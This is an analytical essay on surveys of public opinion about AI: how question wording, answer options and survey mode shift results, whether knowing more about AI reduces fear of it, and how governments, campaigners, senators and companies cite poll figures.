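Ipsos's international surveys ask people whether they agree with a statement, while Pew asks them to choose between opposing views. The two methods gave apparently contradictory results in 2025, as Second Raven points out in the newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?* Americans were almost evenly split on the Ipsos statement that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks, but in Pew's survey five times as many were mainly concerned as mainly excited. Second Raven attributes the difference to people having different kinds of AI in mind. The question format is at least as likely a cause, because the Ipsos statement gives only the favourable view and people tend to agree with statements put to them.

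Pew used a question about foreign policy to show how answer options change the result. When it asked people whether they agreed that military strength is the best way to ensure peace, 55% did. When it offered diplomacy as the alternative, 33% chose military strength. No comparable experiment on AI appears to exist.

Quinnipiac's poll is a partial check on whether people's tendency to agree with statements inflated Ipsos's results, because it asked about excitement and concern in two separate questions without giving statements to agree with. Thirty-five percent of Americans were very or somewhat excited about AI, close to the 38% who had agreed with Ipsos's statement about excitement a year earlier. The tendency to agree therefore probably didn't inflate the American figure much.

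In one poll, 35% of Americans were excited about AI and 80% were concerned, so at least 15% were both. The 35% is therefore compatible with Pew's finding that 9% were "more excited than concerned".

### "No opinion", phones and panels

Offering a "not sure" answer can create an apparent disagreement between surveys. Gallup found in May 2026 that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over ten years. A month later, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, but 14% chose "not sure". Leaving out that answer gives:

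71 / (71 + 5 + 10) ≈ 83%

That is slightly more than Gallup's figure, so Pew's lower number does not indicate greater optimism. The World Risk Poll has the same problem. Its interviewers changed how they invited no-opinion answers between 2019 and 2021, so the results from those years are not directly comparable.

Phone and online surveys usually handle "no opinion" answers differently. In the older phone polls by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026), people could volunteer that they had no opinion, while online respondents can choose that answer if the pollster lists it, or else skip the question. The pollsters warn that moving online may have changed some results. In Quinnipiac's phone poll, 11% gave no opinion on whether AI would do more harm or good, while in the online October poll almost everyone chose "good" or "bad". The negative shares were nearly equal, at 55% and 57%, but the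 positive share was eight points higher online. Perhaps people with no firm view tend to pick "good" when they can't easily say they have no opinion, though the two questions also differed in subject.

A live interviewer can also influence people's answers. In an experiment published in 2015, Pew randomly assigned about 3,000 members of its panel to answer the same questions by phone or online. The results differed by an average of 5.5 points across 60 questions. The gaps were largest on personal or sensitive subjects. For example, 62% of people on the phone said they were very satisfied with their family life, compared with 44% online. Few people are embarrassed by their opinion of AI, so the effect on questions about it is probably smaller, but nobody appears to have measured it. The evidence on face-to-face interviews is weaker still, because pollsters use them mostly in poorer countries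 and phones mostly in richer ones.

The sample can matter more than the wording or answer options. Roser left out opt-in panels and gives an extreme example of their errors. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, compared with 3% in Pew's probability sample. Most questions about AI are less prone to this problem, but it could also distort estimates of rare behaviour, such as using AI for companionship. In countries where fewer people have internet access, online samples also leave out much of the population.

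### Opinions that people make up on the spot

Small changes in wording can affect answers more when people haven't made up their minds. In 1964 the American political scientist Philip Converse argued that many people haven't, even on long-running political issues. Researchers at the University of Michigan had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many switched sides between interviews, although overall national opinion had hardly moved.

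The clearest case was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. People's answers in 1956 predicted their answers in 1960 about as well as they predicted those in 1958. If people had been changing their minds gradually, their answers should have changed more over four years than over two. Converse concluded that a minority held firm views on the question and that the rest answered more or less at random. He later called such answers non-attitudes.

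In 1980 George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati reported asking people whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, a law that didn't exist. About a third gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, the share fell to about a tenth or less. Those who answered weren't necessarily choosing at random, since someone who distrusts Congress could reasonably want to repeal one of its laws without having heard of it. Such answers don't measure support for the law, though they do reveal something about the person.

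People who know little about AI answer questions about it as readily as others do. In Quinnipiac's poll, 19% of Americans said they knew hardly anything about AI. Of these, 98% still rated their excitement about it and 96% rated their concern. Answers to other questions suggest that many people have no settled view. Thirty percent of Annenberg's respondents weren't sure how AI would affect American competition with China. When ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked which party people trusted more on AI, 49% said neither, the highest share for any of 13 issues. Some distrust both parties, but others may not know what either party thinks about AI.

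### What people had in mind

The best way to find out what people mean by "AI" is to let them describe it. In July 2019, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 10,005 people in Australia, Canada, the United States, South Korea, France, Brazil, India and Nigeria, using online panels. The researchers, most of whom worked at Google, deliberately left AI undefined. The Brazilian, Indian and Nigerian samples were more urban than those countries' populations, and 70% of the Indian respondents were men.

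Respondents often described AI as computers or robots that think for themselves, learn or do human work. Others confused AI with the internet or said they didn't know what it was. One Australian could think only of chess programs, and a Brazilian blamed AI for the Boeing 737 Max crashes. An Indian complained that AI had announced their height and weight in public, apparently referring to a talking weighing machine.

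Few people had formed their ideas about AI by knowingly using it. When asked where they had learned about it, 45% named social media, 42% television reports and 40% films or television shows, and only 13% named products that use AI. Chatbots have surely raised that last figure since 2019.

Kelley and colleagues also asked what feelings came to mind when people heard the phrase "artificial intelligence". They sorted the answers into four groups, which could overlap:

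| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Useful | Futuristic | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30% | 15% | 7% | 19% | 42% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 11% | 20% | 39% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 19% | 38% | 31% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 14% | 34% | 25% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 18% | 24% | 27% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 11% | 19% | 41% |

Only 30% of Americans expressed worry without prompting. Many of the 42% in the last column named a technology without any feeling, wrote something unclear or mentioned a less common reaction, such as curiosity. In a multiple-choice question about concern and excitement, all of these people are counted as concerned, excited or somewhere in between.

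The study also offered two middle answers. Among Americans who had heard of AI, 21% said it would be mostly good for society in the long term and 17% said mostly bad. Another 13% expected roughly equal amounts of good and bad, and 40% said it could be either, "depending on what happens". Pollsters who offer only "equally" as a middle answer can't separate these last two groups. People who say it depends may still have a clear opinion, for example that AI will be good if governments regulate it properly.

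### Whether the errors cancel out

Other political scientists have defended opinion surveys against Converse. In 1975 Christopher Achen argued that much of the instability in people's answers came from vague questions. A person with a fixed opinion halfway between "somewhat" and "very" may choose one answer this year and the other next year. In *The Rational Public* (1992), Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro added that random errors largely cancel out in a big sample. They found that American opinion as a whole was mostly stable over decades, and that its changes usually had understandable reasons.

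With two answer options, the effect of random answers is easy to calculate. If a share s of people have real views, a share N of those people are negative, and everybody else picks a side by chance, then:

negative share in the survey = s × N + (1 − s) × 50%

In the October poll, 58% of those who chose a side said AI was bad for society. If a third of them had answered at random, the share of the others who said so would be (58 − 0.33 × 50) / 0.67, or about 62%. Random answers make the public look more evenly divided than it is, but they can't make a minority view look like a majority one.

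Annenberg's survey can be used to test how stable views of AI are, because 1,241 people answered it in both early spring and summer 2026. The correlation between their two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean perfect stability. In a simple version of Converse's model, in which people either hold a fixed view or answer at random, this correlation would mean that about 36% answered at random.

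But the correlation was almost the same, at 0.66, for how often people had used AI in the past month. People know roughly how often they use AI, so the instability in those answers must come from vague options such as "a few times" and "many times", or from real changes in use. The same could be true of their opinions, as Achen argued. The figure for opinions leaves out people who weren't sure, though, and their views are probably the least stable.

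Although individuals changed their answers, the overall result barely moved. The share expecting a negative impact went from 42% to 39%, a change within the margin of error, and the share expecting a positive impact went from 17% to 18%. Over the same four months, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Random answers couldn't have produced a shift that large in one direction, which means many people must have been reacting to something.

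Kelley and colleagues' results also suggest that most answers are not arbitrary. Of the people who expressed excitement in their own words, 49% said elsewhere in the survey that AI would be mostly good for society, compared with 13% of those who expressed worry.

Averaging survey answers cancels out only errors that point in different directions. Zhang concluded in her 2021 review that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as humanlike. If millions of people picture the same film robot when asked about AI, their answers will be similar and stable from year to year, and a larger sample will only measure their view of that robot more precisely.

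## Does knowing more about AI make people less afraid of it?

If many people picture a robot from a film when a pollster asks about AI, teaching them what the technology is might calm them. More generally, the deficit model predicts that fear of a technology falls as knowledge of it rises. This could mean that well-informed people are less afraid than others, or that a person who learns more becomes less afraid. An ordinary survey can test only the first claim, because it compares different people at one time.

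Researchers tested the model on science in general long before they applied it to AI. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) combined 193 national surveys and found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and viewing science favourably. The correlation varied little between cultures but more between fields of science, so it may not hold for AI. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries, for both tested and self-assessed knowledge.

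Education may make people favour science for reasons other than the facts they learn. *Learning to support science*, which uses American data from 2018, notes that support for science is associated with formal education but only weakly with scientific literacy. In *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think*, Besley and Yeo point out that the weak results concern textbook knowledge. They argue that telling people about risks, benefits and whom they can trust does change beliefs and feelings. A low correlation between quiz scores and support for science therefore doesn't prove that informing people is useless.

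### Who is more positive about AI

Many surveys seem to support the deficit model. In Pew's surveys, Americans who had heard a lot about AI were less concerned than those who had heard a little, and AI experts were far less concerned than the public. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) reviews earlier research and concludes that people with less formal education tend to worry more. In Britain, a Tony Blair Institute survey found graduates slightly more likely than others to feel positive about AI's effects on society, according to the news site DIGIT.

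These groups differ in more than knowledge. Graduates earn more on average and may feel more confident of finding another job if they lose theirs to AI. Experts' careers depend on AI. People who like AI are also more likely to read about it and try it, so their attitude may lead to their knowledge rather than the reverse.

People can also be positive about AI and still be afraid of it. In Ipsos's 2021 survey, highly educated people were more likely than people with little education to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, but the two groups were about equally nervous.

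### Self-ratings and test scores

Most of the surveys that link knowledge to attitudes ask people to rate their own knowledge. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) combined three studies that gave the same people both a self-rating questionnaire and a test. The correlations between the two scores were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was 0.055, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.16, which is compatible with no relationship.

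These three studies are a thin basis for a general conclusion. All came from one research programme, surveyed German speakers and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest study carries 77% of the weight, and its published correlation is inconsistent with its published significance level. But the tests of AI knowledge seem sound. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) introduced the test used in the second study. Scores on that test correlated at 0.58 with scores on another test of AI knowledge and at only 0.04 with how much people said they knew.

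*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside that programme, found slightly more agreement between self-ratings and test results. In it, 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan rated themselves on 15 statements, such as "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices", and answered 25 test questions. One question asked which classroom task called for setting a chatbot to give more varied answers, and the correct answer was brainstorming. The correlations between parts of the self-rating and parts of the test ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated themselves and others underestimated themselves, so lowering every self-rating by the same amount wouldn't make the ratings accurate.

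Self-reports look more accurate in Pew's recognition test, where Americans who said they had heard nothing about AI scored far lower than those who said they had heard a lot. Pew asked how much people had heard rather than how much they understood, and its sample included people who knew almost nothing about AI. Self-reports can probably identify that group, but they seem much less reliable for ranking everyone else.

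When self-ratings and test scores are nearly unrelated, a link between self-ratings and attitudes reveals almost nothing about tested knowledge. Suppose that self-rated knowledge correlates at 0.3 with optimism about AI, and at 0.055 with tested knowledge. The correlation between tested knowledge and optimism could then lie anywhere in this range:

0.055 × 0.3 ± √((1 − 0.055²)(1 − 0.3²)) ≈ −0.94 to 0.97

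The surveys that rely on self-ratings may therefore show only that confident people are more positive about AI.

### People who know less and want to use AI more

Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, tested people's knowledge of AI and found that those who knew less were more receptive to it, the opposite of what most people expect. They first asked four groups, including business students and LinkedIn users, whether people who know more about AI want to use it more, and between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. All 36 executives surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

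Tully and colleagues then ran seven studies. They wrote one multiple-choice test of 25 questions and had the chatbots Claude and ChatGPT draft another of 17. The table covers the five studies that compared individuals' test scores with a single measure of receptivity, meaning how inclined people are to use AI. The correlations are calculated from the published t-statistics and degrees of freedom (df), using r = t / √(t² + df).

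| Study | Participants | Measure of receptivity | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for written assignments | −0.23 |
| 3 | 401 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Use of five kinds of AI tool in the past six months | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans from an online quota sample | Preferring AI to a human for five tasks | −0.32 |
| 5 | 1,000 people on Prolific | General readiness to adopt AI | −0.07 |
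| 6 | 1,099 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk | Preferring AI to a human for 26 tasks | −0.19 |

All five correlations are negative but modest. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with the other, which is about 10% in Study 4 and 0.5% in Study 5. The correlation was weakest for the broadest measure, which covered whether AI makes life easier and has more benefits than drawbacks. This measure is also the most similar to an ordinary opinion poll.

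Tully and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that AI seems magical to people who don't know how it works. Someone who thinks that judging a joke takes a sense of humour may feel awe when a computer does it, while someone who knows about pattern matching is less impressed. In Study 4, people with lower scores were more likely to agree with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". Those beliefs statistically accounted for a fairly small part of their greater receptivity, about 0.01 to 0.03 out of a total effect of 0.10 per correct answer.

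Study 7 is a stronger test of the explanation because it varied the tasks. Its 1,006 participants judged either tasks that seem to need human qualities or tasks that don't. People with lower scores were keener on AI for the first kind of task, but people with higher scores were keener on it for the second. This reversal would be expected if AI impresses people only when it appears to do something human.

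### Fear in the same data

Study 5 also measured fear, with statements such as "I fear that artificial intelligence will turn against humans". People who scored lower on the test were more afraid, with a correlation of about −0.11. They also thought AI was less capable, but were slightly more ready to use it.

On fear itself, then, the deficit model's prediction held, in a study best known for seeming to refute it. The difference was small. Going from one standard deviation below the average test score to one above it meant about 4.6 more correct answers, and each went with 0.09 less fear on a seven-point scale:

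4.6 × 0.09 ≈ 0.4 points

People can be drawn to something that frightens them, and awe may include some fear. Teaching people how AI works might therefore make them a little less afraid of it and also a little less interested in using it. Tully and colleagues didn't test this, because they compared people who already knew different amounts about AI rather than teaching anyone.

### Weaknesses of the receptivity studies

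The comparison between countries, Study 1, is the least convincing. It found that people in countries with more AI literacy were less receptive to AI, based on data from 27 countries. But it measured literacy with an index of AI talent, based on things such as AI job titles, online courses and programming activity, and a country can have many AI engineers and a poorly informed public. The data on receptivity came from Ipsos's 2021 survey, which had unrepresentative samples in many emerging countries. Adjusting for human development, which combines income, education and life expectancy, reduced the estimated effect by about 40%.

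Study 3 measured what people had done rather than what they said they would do, which should make it more persuasive. *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalysed its data and confirmed the overall result, but the findings changed when it separated writing assistants such as ChatGPT from the other four kinds of tool (image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps).

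For those four, people who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had about a third lower odds of having used a given tool. The evidence is weakest for writing assistants, the kind of AI that most people now think of first. Their use had no clear relationship with test scores after adjusting for age, income, sex, general knowledge and desire for autonomy. A negative relationship reappeared with the original study's adjustments, which included readiness to adopt technology but not age or income.

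Careless answers could explain some of this. People who click at random will do badly on the test and, on a five-point scale from "never" to "weekly", will on average claim to use each tool occasionally. For each of the four less common tools, between 65% and 78% of participants had never used it, so random clicking would make low scorers look like unusually frequent users. It would distort the results for writing assistants less, because many people did use those. Even the reversal in Study 7 could partly arise this way, if attentive people preferred AI for the tasks that don't need human qualities.

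Tully and colleagues included attention checks in most of their studies to catch careless respondents, though some checks were as easy as subtracting four from twelve. Among the undergraduates, 42% failed a harder check, and the result remained significant when those students were excluded. Carelessness is therefore unlikely to fully explain the correlations, but it may have made them larger.

### Which knowledge, and which attitude

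Some kinds of knowledge may make people more wary of AI. Verí describes an Israeli study that examined several kinds of knowledge among 800 internet users. People who knew more about how to judge AI's claims, or about its effects on society, trusted generative AI less. Accurate information about AI includes its faults, and learning that chatbots invent sources is a good reason to trust them less. The deficit model, which assumes that knowledge reassures people, doesn't account for this.

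Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, studied support for regulation rather than fear. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the United States. To measure knowledge, they asked three factual questions, whose answers were face recognition, the company Anthropic and deepfakes. People who got all three right supported regulating AI more strongly than others did.

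The model also accounted for how risky people thought AI was, so the extra support among knowledgeable people doesn't simply reflect greater fear. Someone can be fairly relaxed about AI and still want rules for it, as most people do for cars. The three questions are a crude test of knowledge, though, since someone could recognise Anthropic's name just from following the news.

The study also shows why education is a poor stand-in for knowledge. Lundgren and Tallberg had people choose between pairs of proposed regulations, some aimed at safety and others at innovation. People with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs still preferred safety, but less strongly than everyone else. If such people worry less about AI, their position in society may be as good an explanation as their knowledge, and a survey that compares graduates with non-graduates can't separate the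 two.

### Growing use alongside steady or rising worry

The trend since 2022 seems to count against the deficit model. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that the share of people who had heard of at least one AI tool rose from 78% to 90% in a year, while weekly use rose from 18% to 34%. Over a longer period, Pew's yearly question shows that concern in the United States jumped and then stayed high.

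Worry about AI has risen slightly in Britain. According to King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), 52% of adults in June 2026 thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 48% in October 2023. The polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 people for the 2026 figure. If the earlier sample was random and about as large, the margin of error for the difference would be about 3 points, so the 4-point rise is barely outside it.

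YouGov found in October 2026 that half of Britons use AI every week despite their worries. Verian's *Nearly seven in ten Britons use AI for at least one purpose* (2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a randomly recruited panel, in which 75% were concerned about irresponsible use of AI and 69% used AI tools. At least 44% of adults must therefore have used AI tools while being concerned about irresponsible use.

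In King's College London's April 2026 survey on AI and work, 41% of the public said they were afraid of AI and 43% expected to use it in future. Because these figures add up to less than 100%, the two groups could be entirely separate, though they probably overlap.

People can use AI and still worry about it. A person may find a chatbot useful for writing letters but fear what AI will do to jobs or elections. Most Britons also recognise that avoiding AI may not be practical.

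People who use AI regularly can still have doubts about it. King's College London found that members of Generation Z were more likely than millennials and baby boomers to use AI regularly, yet they thought its risks outweighed its benefits. But when they picked words for their feelings, they tended to choose "confident" and "excited", while baby boomers were more likely to choose "nervous" and "angry". EY (2026), a consulting firm that advises businesses on AI, found that educated white-collar workers were among the most frequent users and often the most sceptical about how institutions manage AI.

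### Why the national trend can't settle the question

National worry can rise even if learning about AI makes each person calmer. Suppose that people who know a lot about AI are 10 percentage points less likely to be worried than others, and that learning causes the whole difference. If the share who know a lot grows by 20 points, national worry should fall by 2 points. But if alarming news makes everyone 14 points more likely to worry during the same years, the total still rises:

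0.20 × (−10) + 14 = +12 points

In Pew's surveys of Americans, concern about AI rose sharply between 2022 and 2023, both among people who had heard a lot about it and among those who had heard a little.

Comparing users over time has a similar problem, because the group keeps changing. Enthusiasts usually try a new product first. Imagine that 18% of adults use a chatbot and 30% of them are worried about AI. Another 26% of adults then start using it, of whom 55% were already worried. The share of worried users becomes:

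(18 × 30 + 26 × 55) / 44 ≈ 45%

Worry among users has risen by 15 points only because different people now use AI, not because anyone has changed their mind. Such a shift could also hide a real drop in worry among people who gain experience with AI. To separate the effect of experience from the change in who uses AI, a pollster would have to interview the same people before and after they started using it, and compare them with people who hadn't started.

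### Teaching people and measuring them again

Even when a survey follows the same people over time, a change in attitude may have come first and led them to try AI. An experiment can rule this out by choosing at random who learns about the technology. Kelley and colleagues' 2018 pilot was a very small version of such an experiment. Reading a definition of AI made little difference to people's answers, but a definition teaches very little.

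In a supplementary study, Tully and colleagues encouraged people to base their decisions on how capable and efficient AI was, without teaching them more about it. This seemed to weaken the link between low literacy and receptivity, though the researchers call the evidence only "directional".

Studies of courses come closer to testing whether knowledge reduces fear. Zhang and colleagues mention a two-day workshop for 25 primary school teachers in Taiwan, after which the teachers were more competent with AI. This shows that a short course can raise competence, but not that it reduces fear. People who sign up for a course may also be more open to AI than those who fear it most.

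A convincing experiment would test knowledge and measure fear in a broad sample, teach a randomly chosen half, and question everyone again some months later. The untaught half is essential for comparison because events also change opinion. Worry among Americans rose by 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, so a course that reduced worry by 5 points over that period could have looked like a failure. The content of the course would matter too, because lessons on how a spam filter works and lessons on how chatbots make mistakes may have opposite effects on fear, even though both increase knowledge of AI.

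## How governments, companies and campaigners use the figures

Some governments cite surveys as a reason to teach people about AI or to win their trust, while campaigners cite similar surveys as a reason to slow the technology down. The percentages are usually accurate. A more common problem is that the pollster asked about something slightly different from the policy the survey is used to justify.

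### Worry as an obstacle to adoption

Neudert, Knuutila and Howard used the first World Risk Poll to advise governments. In the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *Global public opinion split on benefits of AI, finds new Oxford study* (2020), Neudert said that using AI in public administration would require "convincing citizens in many countries" that its benefits outweighed its risks.

But Gallup had asked about help and harm in general, not about public administration. Someone who expected robots to destroy factory jobs might still be happy for a tax office to use software that catches errors. The release also described the 47% of North Americans who expected harm as "worried about use of AI in public life", which is a different opinion. Neudert's conclusion assumes that the benefits outweigh the risks and that citizens need to be persuaded of this. However, Neudert put persuasion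 second, after careful design and "persistent accountability", which would give citizens a reason to be convinced.

The UK government has used its tracker in a similar way. In a 2023 blog post on the third wave, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote that the public had "high hopes" for AI in services such as healthcare, and that the survey would help the government earn "justified public trust". The post mentioned worries about jobs and creativity but left out that "scary" was the most common word people chose for AI, and that more people expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

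The post's argument about regulation has better support. People were comfortable with AI that detects cancer in a scan but less comfortable with AI that marks homework, and the government cited its "context-based" approach, in which different sectors have different rules. The results fit that approach, but they would fit the EU's AI Act equally well, since it also treats risky uses more strictly than harmless ones.

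Gilbert and Zandermann (2025) argue in *What the UK Thinks About AI* that distrust holds back adoption. They wrote for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants the government to adopt AI faster and has received large donations from the foundation of Larry Ellison, co-founder of the software company Oracle. Ipsos surveyed 3,727 UK adults for them in 2025. Thirty-nine percent saw AI as more of a risk to the economy, and 20% saw it as more of an opportunity. The most common barrier to using AI was a lack of trust in its content, which 38% mentioned. Gilbert and Zandermann call this "a serious problem" because the government's plans for growth depend on people using AI.

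But people who don't trust a chatbot's answers may be right, in which case the remedy is a better chatbot. Gilbert and Zandermann largely accept this. They say marketing won't be enough, and they want the government to test AI in real public services and show whether it helps. Distrust was justified in one of their own examples, SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting benefit fraud that shut down after a court ruled against it.

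Gilbert and Zandermann have weaker evidence that trust and use feed each other in what they call "a self-reinforcing spiral". Among weekly users, 26% saw AI as a risk to society, compared with 56% of non-users. Weekly users remained more positive after the Institute adjusted for demographic differences, but a single survey can't establish such a spiral. Worry hasn't obviously stopped adoption in Britain, where both have grown. Use might have grown faster if people had been less worried, but the survey doesn't measure by how much.

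### Low knowledge as a case for teaching

In the same survey, 34% said they knew at least a fair amount about AI, 54% said they knew a little, and 11% said they knew nothing about it or hadn't heard of it. Gilbert and Zandermann recommend training designed with employers and unions, a televised lecture series, and open days at institutions that use AI.

The UK government has made the same argument. In January 2026 it published the Ipsos survey in which only 17% of adults said they could explain AI in detail, and expanded a programme to give 10 million workers AI skills by 2030. The 17% figure is weak support for the programme, since most people who use a spreadsheet well couldn't explain in detail how it works. The finding that only 28% felt confident using AI tools is closer to what the training is meant to change.

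The AI literacy rule in Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, required companies that supply or use AI systems to make sure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough for their work. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a milder duty on governments and itself to encourage AI training for staff. Surveys of the general public have little bearing on either version, because both concern people who operate AI at work. The Melbourne study is more relevant because it surveyed employees, two in three of whom had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

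Training may also fail to make people less worried or more enthusiastic about AI, and it doesn't seem to be what worried workers want most. Dreksler and colleagues cite research by Busemeyer and Tober (2023) on 24 OECD countries, in which people worried about automation gave more support to compensation for lost jobs, but not to education and retraining. A government that responds to fear of unemployment with training may be offering something useful, but not what worried people asked for.

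### Worry as a mandate to regulate or slow down

Campaigners treat public worry about AI as a mandate for politicians to act. They had new figures to cite in autumn 2026, after AI researchers and company leaders publicly warned in September about losing control of the technology.

Quinnipiac University reported on 30 September that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably be very concerned, so the 73% is not the share who expect one. Many may also have been thinking of human misuse. When Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

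The September warnings don't seem to have changed people's general view of AI. Fifty-three percent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

Another result from the same poll is more useful to a campaigner. Eighty-six percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. The question includes both a policy and a drawback, but the drawback is mild because many people would welcome slower development. A harder test would include a delay to something they want, such as new medical treatments.

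AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) shows how many people might welcome slower development. AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press news agency and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults from a probability panel between 24 and 28 September. Sixty-four percent said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said too quickly. The Republican majority is less certain because it is narrow and the survey's overall margin of error was 2.9 points.

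AP-NORC's questions about government priorities are more relevant to policy than the judgement that AI is developing "too fast", which doesn't specify who should do what about it. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten people thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. People rated each aim separately and could have called all of them important, but only about half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China, which is President Trump's main reason for opposing a slowdown.

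CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports as the main finding of its September poll that most people who want AI to slow down don't want it to stop. When Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated.

### How two senators used the polls

In *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear*, an article for the Wall Street Journal, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, used Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll to argue for a national moratorium on building AI data centres. He began with five of the poll's figures, some of which support the moratorium much more strongly than others.

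Sanders wrote that 55% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good. The survey question was about harm and good in people's "day-to-day lives", as Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported. Sanders's omission of that phrase changes the meaning, but probably not by much, since 57% of respondents to a later poll said AI was bad for society.

The best of the five figures is the 74% who said the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% in April 2025. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked exactly that question, and only 13% said the government was doing enough. This is good evidence that Americans want more regulation, though it doesn't show which kind.

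Sanders also cited the 65% who opposed a new data centre in their own community. But people can object to a data centre near their home while accepting one elsewhere, and the proposed moratorium would stop construction everywhere. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason for their opposition and 64% cited water use. Sanders mentioned both, but wrote much more about jobs, privacy, democracy and human extinction. Making data centres pay for their own power might satisfy many opponents without making AI safer.

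In September 2026 Sanders proposed going further. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human thinking, and pause advanced AI development. The polling firm Data for Progress then asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. According to the progressive news site Common Dreams, 68% supported it, including 63% of Republicans, and 25% opposed it.

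This time the question matched the policy. But it combined a temporary pause with a permanent ban, so voters who supported only one had to accept or reject both. It also lacked a milder alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (AI Policy Institute, June 2026) reported that voters preferred required safeguards to both no regulation and a ban. Some of the 68% would probably have chosen safeguards if Data for Progress had offered that option.

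The *AI Accountability Agenda*, from the office of Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, makes a broader claim. It cites four results: half of Americans are more concerned than excited about AI, 57% of voters think its risks outweigh its benefits, 71% of Americans think it is advancing too quickly, and 18% of young people feel hopeful about it. It concludes, "Congress must regulate AI now."

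None of the four questions was about regulation, so they support Markey's general conclusion only indirectly. The conclusion is still sound, because he could have cited Quinnipiac's 74%. The four figures give weaker support to the agenda's particular bills, one of which would raise taxes on the investment income of people earning over $1 million. Rutgers found that fewer than one in ten Americans would let AI make the final decision on hiring, loans or parole without human supervision, which is much better support for Markey's proposed limits on automated hiring and firing.

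### What companies do with surveys

AI companies run their own surveys. In October 2026 Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, based on August surveys of its staff and of US adults. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

The comparison shows that the forecasts differ widely, but not whose is better. Anthropic's staff know more about where the technology is heading and may have worked with models that the public hasn't seen. But people who expect little from AI are less likely to work there, and any who do may have been less likely to respond to the survey. Staff also have a financial interest in AI's success. Markey's office says Anthropic and OpenAI are moving towards stock market listings at valuations that could approach $1 trillion,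 and investors pay more for a company if they believe its products will soon make great discoveries.

Anthropic asked about what AI will be able to do, so the 39% is not a measure of support either. Someone who became convinced that AI would soon rival Nobel laureates might well become more afraid of it.

The most relevant figures for companies that merely use AI are about their own reputation. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, concluded that the industry "needs to give people a reason to welcome AI". That is fair, but part of the distrust is about how companies behave, and a more useful product wouldn't necessarily reduce that part.

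### Should uninformed opinions count for less?

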